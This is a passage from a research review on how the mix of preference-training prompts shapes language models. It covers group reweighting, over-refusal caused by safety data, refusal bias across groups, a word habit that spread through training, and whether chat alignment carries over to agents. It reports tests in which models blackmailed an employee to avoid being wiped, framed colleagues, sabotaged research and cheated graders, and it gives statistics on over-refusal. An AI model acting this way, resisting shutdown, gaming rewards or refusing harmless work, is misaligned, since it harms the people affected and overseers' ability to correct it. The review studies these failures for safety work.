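The method can keep favoring a group whose loss no model could reduce further. If raters split 60–40 on every prompt in one group and 90–10 on every prompt in another, the lowest possible average losses are 0.67 and 0.33. The objective would keep favoring the first group even after the model had learned its preferences perfectly. *STaR-DRO* (2026) also warns that preference datasets usually have few examples per group, so reweighting all the groups at once can amplify noise. It proposes concentrating on the few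 groups where the model persistently does worse.

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) accounts for unavoidable losses by first training a specialist model on each dataset. It then trains a general model to match every specialist. The general model's excess loss on each comparison is its loss minus the specialist's, or zero if its loss is no higher. Training emphasizes the datasets with the largest average excess loss, either by weighting their losses more heavily or by sampling from them more often. The method takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, including those for the specialists.

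The researchers tested this on Zephyr's SFT model, first with comparisons from Chatbot Arena and a coding dataset, then with a safety dataset added. The table gives MBPP scores and, for the three-dataset version, the average across five tests of chat, coding and safety.

| Training | MBPP, arena and code | MBPP, arena, code and safety | Average, arena, code and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.9 | 49.9 | 39.2 |
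| All comparisons pooled | 37.8 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Equal share for each dataset | 36.3 | 27.7 | 45.0 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 51.4 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Adaptive sampling | 51.1 | 55.8 | 53.2 |

Pooling arena and coding data made the model worse at coding than it had been before preference training, and worse than training on either dataset alone (44.6 for arena, 52.2 for code). Adding safety data to the pool restored the score, much as Olmo 3 did worse on HumanEval+ without safety prompts. But safety data did not consistently help coding, even within this experiment. When each dataset had an equal share, adding safety data lowered the MBPP score further, from 36.3 to 27.7.

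The adaptive methods avoided these losses. Adaptive reweighting raised the average score by 9.42 points over equal shares, the largest gain advertised for these methods. The gain was 3.43 points over pooling the data, which worked better than equal shares in that case. With another pair of datasets, for general helpfulness and safety, equal shares came within a point of both adaptive methods.

Better shares may not be the main reason for the improvement. In the arena-and-code experiment, adaptive sampling favored arena data at first but finished with only slightly more weight on it than on code. Yet it scored 51.1 on MBPP, against 36.3 with fixed equal shares. The method also stops training on any comparison once the general model matches the specialist, which probably prevented some of the damage that Ettinger and colleagues saw when DPO ran too long. Running the equal-share version with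 the same stopping rule would separate the two effects.

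## How does the prompt mix change what a model refuses?

When developers add harmful prompts paired with refusals to a model's training data, the model refuses more harmful requests, but also more harmless requests that resemble them. Adding harmless prompts on the same subjects undoes part of this over-refusal. The form of the refusals in the training data also matters. Raters on different sites disagree about whether refusing is good. Some of the refusals users see today come from separate filters, which companies have deliberately made strict.

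### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose every training prompt about killing asks for help with hurting someone, and the preferred answer is always a refusal. The model could learn to refuse requests to hurt people, or to refuse any request that contains the word "kill." Both rules give the right answer on every training prompt, because the training data has no questions like how to kill weeds, where the rules would give different answers.

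A small statistical model shows how much can depend on this. Let s be 1 if a prompt touches the sensitive subject and h be 1 if its intent is harmful, and suppose

P(refuse) = σ(c + a·s + b·h)

If c is −4, the model refuses an ordinary prompt 2% of the time. To refuse harmful prompts 98% of the time, the weight on the subject (a) and the weight on harmful intent (b) must add up to 8. Because s and h are always equal in this training data, the data determines only the sum of a and b. The model refuses 2% of harmless prompts on the subject if a is 0, 50% if a is 4, and 98% if a is 8. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training raises each to 4. A real model may put more weight on the subject, because words are easier to detect than intentions.

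Harmless prompts about killing, paired with helpful answers, force *a* down. Harmless prompts about cooking affect only *c*, because *s* is 0 for them. A pool of mostly harmless prompts can therefore still teach a model to refuse a whole subject. English-only training created the same kind of ambiguity about which language to answer in.

### Adding more safety data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned three early open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe answers from GPT-3.5, mostly refusals. Without these safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its answers much less harmful.

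When the training data included 2,000 safety examples (9% of the total), the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts. These came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that resemble unsafe ones. The model's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind, but they did not test this by adding some.

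They also found that safety training did not fully carry over from one form of prompt to another. Models that had seen harmful requests only as questions followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on harmful requests phrased as instructions. A narrow mix can therefore make a model refuse too little as well as too much.

Meta ran a larger experiment for *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for the recipe for a candy called "Christmas Crack."

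Meta also showed how the answer to one request, for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, changed with the share of safety data used in training. Models trained with up to 10% of the data wrote the jokes. With 25%, the model objected but offered a few mild ones, and with 50% it refused. As the share rose from 1% to 100%, the answer's safety score increased from 0.05 to 0.93 and its helpfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.38.

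*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than those with 70 billion to reach similar safety. The smaller models also had more trouble staying safe while keeping false refusals low. Most of the experiments below use small models, so they may overstate this difficulty for the largest ones.

A newer experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), varied both the number of safety examples and the form of their answers. Each answer was a bare refusal, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with the safe XSTest prompts.

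| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Reason only | Refusal and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

With 2,048 bare refusals, compliance fell to 16%. All the models in the table complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts, so the extra caution made the model almost no safer.

More safety data thus caused more over-refusal only when the answers were bare refusals. A bare refusal is nearly the same for every request, so a model can easily learn to produce it in response to a surface cue. An explanation has to mention what is harmful about the particular request. But answers that combined a refusal with a reason also did badly, which suggests that models overgeneralize the stock refusal even when a reason accompanies it.

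### Harmless prompts that look harmful

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), two models trained only on harmful prompts refused more than 78% of harmless requests that were worded like attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Mixing in an equal number of such harmless requests lowered the rate to between 30% and 66% and made the models only slightly easier to misuse. The mixed runs used twice as many prompts, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals.

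The best ratio is less clear. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 harmless but toxic-looking prompts and varied the number of toxic ones. Two or three toxic prompts for each harmless one worked best. With fewer, the model did not learn to separate the two kinds. At five to one, the toxic prompts dominated the loss, another example of a compromise that favors the majority. But the total number of prompts changed along with the ratio, so two or three to one may not be best for a larger pool.

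*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in training. Only about 10% of the harmless ones come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, and the rest are general instructions. Prompts that only look harmful therefore make up about 5% of the mix. By the argument above, the model probably learns to distinguish harmful intent from a sensitive subject mostly from these prompts.

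Different kinds of harmless training prompts also reduce different kinds of false refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) turned harmful prompts, including political ones, into pairs of a harmful paraphrase and a harmless prompt on the same topic. Training on the harmless prompts from these pairs mainly reduced false refusals on other pairs of this kind. Training on a separate set of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording reduced false refusals of prompts worded that way. The paper also varied the length of its political prompts because generated prompts tended to be short. If only the harmful prompts were short, a model could learn to associate short prompts with harm.

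### What the helpful-and-harmless data associates with harm

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which many developers have used, lacks much of this contrast. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the dataset, found almost no overlap in subject between the dataset's two parts. The helpfulness conversations covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays. The red-team prompts fell into ten clusters: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and irrelevant prompts, such as one asking whether time only flows forward.

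The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the red-team prompts, while "old," "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts.

Chehbouni and colleagues then read 4,200 of the answers that raters had judged less harmful. Only 11.8% refused properly or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and raters chose them only because the other answer was worse.

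To see what models learn from this data, the researchers trained three older models with no earlier safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. One version of the data had only the helpfulness part, one was the full dataset, and one left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young." The table shows how often each model refused XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts.

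| Training data | GPT-2, safe | GPT-2, unsafe | Pythia, safe | Pythia, unsafe | OPT, safe | OPT, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| All data | 33.7% | 61.2% | 16.0% | 44.2% | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| No identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Chehbouni and colleagues also took 50 prompts related to discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. The GPT-2 model trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older." Leaving prompts with identity terms out of the data reduced refusals for almost every group.

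This is the most direct evidence that a prompt pool can make a model treat groups differently, because the starting models and the training method stayed the same. But the filter also made the dataset smaller, and the models trained on the filtered data also refused fewer unsafe prompts. GPT-2's refusals fell by 31% on safe prompts and by 20% on unsafe ones, so part of the improvement probably reflects a general drop in refusing. Removing the same number of prompts at random would have shown how large that part was. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly after filtering.

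The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry," which also catch expressions of confusion like "I'm so sorry I don't understand." Nearly half the preferred answers they read were failures of this kind, so the models had probably learned to say they didn't understand as well as to refuse out of caution.

### Uneven refusals in newer models

Newer models also refuse unevenly, though the studies that show this compare finished models without changing their training prompts. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the group named in a request. Among religions, every model tested refused most often when the request named Jews or Muslims, the two groups that Chehbouni and colleagues found more often in red-team prompts. Among nationalities, refusal rates for Mexicans were always in the top three, while those for Americans,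 Canadians and the French were near the bottom. Frequent refusals can protect a group if the requests are for insults, but they mean worse service if the requests are ordinary questions.

*VISTA* (2026) measured how often image models refused to describe people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision's rates ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian people. Four other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so developers can evidently avoid most such refusals.

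Fewer studies cover differences based on who the user is. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to answer a survey about abortion as 627 invented people. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 61.2% of the people without a high school education and 4.2% of those with some college. No other model refused at all. Some refusals included a statement that the request involved a minor, so the model may have been reacting to age rather than education. The study also described each person in the prompt, and real users seldom list their characteristics.

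*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that bias tests can miss all of this if they discard refusals before scoring the answers. It found that Llama 3.1 8B's refusals differed by nationality, but warns that prompts about North Koreans may set off refusals related to sanctions.

### Raters who punish refusals

A refusal that is preferred in one dataset can be rejected in another. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find such patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. The method converts the two answers in each comparison into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using about four of 32 possible features. GPT-5 reads five comparisons in which a feature is strong and describes the feature, and another model checks the description against other comparisons.

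Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + w·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more answer A has of the feature than answer B does, and ℓ is their difference in length. The weight w shows whether raters favor the feature when length is held fixed. The table lists some of the results, converted to changes in an answer's win rate.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
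|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 |
| Helpful-and-harmless | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

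These are correlations, and the requests differ between datasets. But Movva and colleagues looked at arena comparisons with a strong refusal feature and found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

A developer who pools the two sources therefore changes the raters' standards along with the prompts. As a rough illustration, suppose both groups of raters judge the same requests, and refusals win 34.5% of the time in the arena and 57% in Anthropic's data. If arena votes make up 10% of the comparisons, refusals win 54.8% overall. At β = 0.1, with a starting model that refuses half the time, the best policy would then refuse about 87% of the time. If arena votes make up half the comparisons, the best policy would refuse about 15% of the time.

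Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the labels, with the prompts and answers fixed. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the arena data, then reversed the preferred answer in up to 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores for mathematics, instruction following and other skills did not change significantly. Much of the reward model's poor safety score therefore came from the votes rather than the arena's prompts. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected reward model, so the effect on a chat model's refusals is unknown.

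### Sexual content and other contested topics

Whether those votes needed correcting depends partly on policy. Arena voters still preferred sexual content after Movva and colleagues removed every comparison in which either answer explicitly refused, so they seem to want the content itself as well as dislike refusals. Their votes are wrong labels for a company that bans explicit content, as Anthropic does, but may be right for a service that offers adult role-play. The relabeled examples included both illegal and sexual requests, so the correction applied one standard that most companies share and another on which they differ.

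Whether a model should refuse to write the roast jokes in Meta's experiment also depends on policy. A company could reasonably decide that its model should decline to write insults. The refusal would then be correct, and a benchmark that counts it as over-refusal would be based on a different policy.

The prompt mix affects how accurately a model follows whatever refusal policy its developer chooses. A model that should write love scenes but not explicit ones needs comparisons for both kinds of request. Deleting every sexual prompt from an open chat log would remove both.

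On controversial topics, PRISM's raters likewise disliked both answers that declined to give a view and answers that were too definite. They seem to prefer balanced answers, which a model can't learn from comparisons between a refusal and an answer that takes a side.

### Current models

The strongest current models seldom refuse harmless requests on many everyday sensitive subjects. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts related to the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. However, in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

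Refusal results depend heavily on the subjects tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. On a broader set of tests by another company, Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed off only about 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and most of those were science questions.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. It still bars work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could be misused. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Adding harmless cybersecurity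 prompts to the chat model's preference pool would not remove the classifiers' blocks, because the classifiers are separate from the chat model and have their own training data and thresholds.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore send the same harmless prompt and get different responses, even if the model is working as OpenAI intended.

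## Can a habit rewarded on a few prompts spread to all answers?

Rewarding a habit on one kind of prompt can make it more common on prompts where it wasn't rewarded. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin," which began after OpenAI rewarded a playful style in one optional personality. Other habits, such as long answers full of lists, seem to come mostly from raters' preferences across many kinds of prompts.

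### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor." OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common.

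The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin." Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

That could simply mean the model was following its instructions to be playful. OpenAI therefore compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the answers with either word. Those answers may have been more playful in other ways too. Adding the word to otherwise identical answers would have shown whether the word itself raised the reward. But in the formula from Soubki and colleagues, a trait can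 spread just by being correlated with reward.

OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

A simple model shows what an equal proportion could mean. Suppose

P(goblin) = σ(a + b)

where *a* depends on the system prompt and *b* is the same for all prompts. If the word is rare and training raises *b* by 1.1, the probability roughly triples everywhere. A rate of 0.78% under the Nerdy prompt would become about 2.3%, and a rate of 0.01% elsewhere would become about 0.03%. The word spreads, but it is still 78 times as common under the Nerdy prompt. If training had changed only the Nerdy prompt's *a*, the other rate would not have moved.

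A habit can therefore spread to all kinds of answers and still be rare in most of them. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post from just before OpenAI's explanation, asked five GPT-5 models ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.5. The post treats this as evidence against a training artifact, but if a word appears in 1% of a model's answers, a sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

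### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less often. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earn a high reward contain a creature word, so the model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as SFT examples, and the next model learns the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

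Under the standard objective, such a loop could compound. If answers with goblins earn 0.1 more reward and β is 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.7. If the next model starts by imitating those answers and then trains on the same reward, the odds rise to about 7.4 times their original level. The KL penalty doesn't pull the second model back to the original rate, because its reference policy already produces these answers at the higher rate. OpenAI has not published the size of its reward, so these numbers are illustrative.

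GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, it also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant," and the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

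### How small a slice is enough?

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of its training prompts used that personality, so the goblin case doesn't show that 2.5% of training prompts can change a whole model. The reward was also at fault, since the same prompts would probably not have produced the habit with a reward that didn't favor creatures. OpenAI reports no training run that left out only the Nerdy reward, so its account rests on careful investigation rather than a controlled experiment.

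Still, after this case, a developer can't assume that a mistake in the reward for one specialized group of prompts will affect only the users who send such prompts.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on small slices of data in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with about 71,600 comparisons and removed all those containing lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer labeled as better, and trained reward models on the result. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted answer in 200 test pairs.

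| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 comparisons were enough to create a clear preference for lists. The standard error is around 3 points, so the later increases for lists are less certain.

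The researchers then used several of these reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts from the same dataset as the original comparisons. They trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting pairs with DPO. When the reward model's training data included extra bold-text pairs (1.4% of the total), the Llama model wrote more bold text on a different set of prompts. But the researchers had removed every other comparison involving these formats, so nothing in the data opposed the new pairs. In an ordinary preference dataset, the other comparisons might weaken the effect of so few pairs.

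### When the habit stays where it was learned

Whether a habit spreads also depends on the context in which the model learns it. To test this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers that all mentioned goblins. They kept the system prompt the same throughout each run, then counted mentions of goblins in the models' answers under that system prompt and under others.

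| How the model learned to mention goblins | Same system prompt | Other system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| The same, with the original model's ordinary answers mixed in | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Under a distinctive persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a distinctive persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

One of the personas was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Training under it alone left a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others, so the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but the last row of the table suggests an explanation. After a first stage of training with no system prompt, the rate under other system prompts was 46.4%, and the persona training then raised it to 68.0%. Training under a persona can thus spread a habit that the model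 already has in its ordinary answers. OpenAI's models had been through much more training, and they may already have mentioned goblins in their ordinary answers when the Nerdy training began.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every system prompt. To measure how far a system prompt moves the model from this default, they compared the model's average internal activity over 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt. Across 15 system prompts and four habits, habits spread less when they were learned under prompts that moved the model further from its default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

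The second row of the table matters most for choosing a prompt mix. If every training example mentions goblins, the examples fit both the rule "mention goblins" and the rule "mention goblins under this system prompt." Adding examples of ordinary answers without the system prompt rules out the first rule, just as including harmless questions about killing weeds rules out refusing every prompt with the word "kill." A developer training a new personality can therefore limit its spread by including ordinary prompts and answers in the same training run.

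The goblin experiment used supervised fine-tuning, where every example teaches the habit directly. The same researchers also ran an experiment closer to OpenAI's, using reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems under a system prompt that described an expert Python programmer, and the model could trick the grader by writing its own test. After training, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

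An ordinary KL penalty stopped the cheating but removed most of the accuracy gain. When the researchers instead penalized changes only in the answers the model gave with no system prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four system prompts they tested, and the model kept most of the accuracy gain. This penalty protected the default behavior because the researchers computed it on default prompts.

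Very different habits have spread in other training runs. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write code with many helper functions because such code earned high rewards. The model then used this style even where doing so broke a rule about function names. Spread can also be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior in domains outside the training data.

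### Long answers and lists

A style can also become common because raters prefer it on most prompts, rather than because it spread from a few. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer wanted).

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such preferences by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Reward models and chat models acting as judges favored the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the structured answer won 65.5% of the comparisons in which only one answer was structured.

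The gap between 65.5% and 89.5% doesn't show that the models exaggerated people's preference for structure. The answers in the training data differed in many ways besides structure, while the rewritten pairs isolated it. People also strongly preferred the structured answers in the rewritten pairs. Reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with over half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. So the preference for lists may largely reflect what people like, at least on the short questions in this test.

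Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer had one of the exaggerated features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the correction weakened a preference that had already matched people's.

Preference data can favor longer answers even when no person judges them. GPT-4.1 judged some of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data and tended to favor longer answers. In other pairs, a large model supplied the preferred answer and a small model supplied the rejected one, and the large model wrote more. In a fifth of the pairs from each method, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

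The model's answers became much shorter. Its scores on mathematics tests dropped, but the team nearly always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. Later reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from this version, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of the fixed space allowed for each response. The filter may also have altered the prompt mix slightly, since it removed more pairs from prompts whose answers tend to vary widely in length.

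The training method adds to the problem. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduced the influence of length on DPO's loss. The average length of Llama 3 8B's answers on a chat benchmark fell from 393 tokens to 308, a drop that a different mix of prompts can't explain.

### Separating the mix from the labels

The prompt mix could still produce a style if raters want different styles for different tasks. Suppose lists win 80% of comparisons on how-to questions and 30% on personal advice. The overall win rate for lists is then

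0.8 · D + 0.3 · (1 − D)

where D is the share of how-to questions. It is 75% if how-to questions make up 90% of the pool and 40% if they make up 20%. A model with a single setting for all prompts would, at β = 0.1 and starting from even odds, use lists almost always with the first pool and about 2% of the time with the second. The raters gave the same judgments on each task in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the mix.

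Researchers could test this in a real model by keeping the comparisons for each task fixed, changing only each task's share of the data, and measuring how often the trained models use lists on each task. If the models used lists less often for personal advice as its share grew, the mix would be at least partly responsible. If raters prefer lists on every task, changing the shares should make little difference. A second set of runs could keep the prompts and answers fixed and relabel comparisons until lists won half the time on every task, so that any drop in lists would come from the labels.

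Zhang, Xiong and colleagues came close to the second test by running DPO on the same prompts with different reward models. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) is closer to the first. It kept a reward for correct answers and added persona prompts to the training, and the models stayed in character better. But it added a new kind of prompt instead of varying the shares of existing ones, and its reward involved no raters who might prefer lists.

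## Do models aligned on chat prompts behave as well when they act as agents?

Good behavior learned in chat doesn't always carry over to agents, which are models that work through tools over several steps, for example by reading a company's email and sending replies. Anthropic taught its Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely through chat, and they sometimes behaved badly in tests where they acted as agents. Adding agentic prompts to the training data helps. But a small set of chats about ethical dilemmas worked about as well as a far larger set of prompts resembling the tests, so the lack of tools in the training prompts can't be the whole problem.

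### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the wipe.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for why Claude misbehaved as an agent. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the misbehavior. Training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the alignment training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

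Anthropic's researchers think Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent largely because the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat with no tool use. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if training had linked good behavior to the Claude character.

In another experiment, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on generic chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, so a model's earlier expectations about AIs affect what it does in these tests. This doesn't rule out the other two explanations, because starting with better expectations could help even if later training were partly to blame.

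Kutasov and colleagues also found that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of the new data. They take this as evidence against both other explanations. But these runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so they hardly test whether training for other skills, such as coding, weakens alignment.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and found that they also misbehaved on unrelated tests. RLHF with chat-like prompts fixed the models' behavior in chat but not in agentic tasks, and adding agentic prompts helped. A gap in the training prompts can therefore explain why misbehavior survives alignment training, even when something else caused the misbehavior.

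Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, partly replicated this work at the UK AI Security Institute, using Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent and varied greatly between tests of the same model. One version of Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of questions about alignment, so asking it questions would not have revealed most of the problem. The replication concerns how the misbehavior arises, so the finding that training on chat-like prompts fixes it only in chat still rests on Anthropic's own models.

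### Test-like dilemmas and ethical advice

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Claude wrote scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. Across three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

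They got much better results by changing the answers. They generated new ones with added instructions that told the assistant, for example, to think carefully about its role and act openly within established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the chance to misbehave.

Finally, they built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. It was about a tenth the size of the first dataset.

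| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats giving advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice chats worked as well as training on a test-like dataset 28 times larger, and it produced the best overall result on a broader automated test of alignment. Training on test-like dilemmas improved scores on the tests they resembled but did not reduce misbehavior on the broader test. This is risky because a developer could lose the ability to detect the problem without having fixed it.

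The prompts therefore didn't need to include tool use to improve an agent's behavior. Although the chats had no agentic format, they raised many of the same ethical issues as the tests, including oversight, inconvenient rules and tempting shortcuts. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses do more without human approval. The researchers had produced such prompts by starting from the worry that a model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. Few people bring ethical problems like these to a chatbot, so adding more ordinary chats would probably not have had the same effect.

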